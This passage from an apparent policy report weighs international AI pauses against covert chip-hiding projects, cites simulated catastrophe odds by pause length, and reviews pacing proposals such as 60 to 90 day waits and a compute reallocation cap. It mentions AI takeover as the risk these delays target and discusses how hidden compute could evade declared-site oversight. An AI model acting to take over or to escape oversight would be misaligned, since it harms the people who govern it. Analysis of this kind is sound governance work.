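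A secret project would also need a smaller share of a country's chips each year. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) shows that a laboratory starting a year late would have four times as many chips, so it could repeat the same research path with an eighth of its compute instead of half. After five years it would need about 0.05%. If 1% of a country's compute stayed outside the declared sites, it would match the leader's original research budget in less than three years. During a pause the open projects stand still, and a covert project only has to pass them. Rodriguez and Cox say that a covert project on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones, which is plausible while the open ones are advancing.

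Governments could respond by tightening the standard for detection every year, by stopping the growth of compute, or by scheduling an earlier restart and deciding then whether to renew the pause. In Gan's simulation, a shorter pause still lowers the chance of catastrophe a good deal, from 80% in a race to 27% with a mutual pause of one year, 7% with two and 2.3% with three. A fourth year lowers it only to 1.5%. Those figures assume that the danger ends for everyone when the first country reaches the top of the scale. If the other country's AI remains dangerous until it reaches the top too, the two-year pause leaves a 79% chance of catastrophe.

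### Shorter delays without a treaty

Most proposals to pace AI development in late 2026 are much more modest. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, suggested in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a company might wait 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes Amodei as calling a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland, who co-wrote Plan A, replies that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead over China allows, so the United States will need an international deal.

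In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose a measure that could come first. Companies would disclose how they use their chips, auditors would check the disclosures, and a 15% cap would move compute from capabilities research to customers and safety work. Larsen and Dean estimate that starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They expect that to be too little to prevent an AI takeover and want governments to spend the year negotiating a longer delay.

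In Gan's main example, a leader that halts on its own has twelve months before the follower overtakes it, and one that slows down can keep its lead for longer. A wait of 60 to 90 days fits easily within those twelve months, even if a company repeats it for a few generations of models. But if the follower already had as much compute as the leader, it would overtake in 4.4 months, and a three-month wait would use up most of that time.
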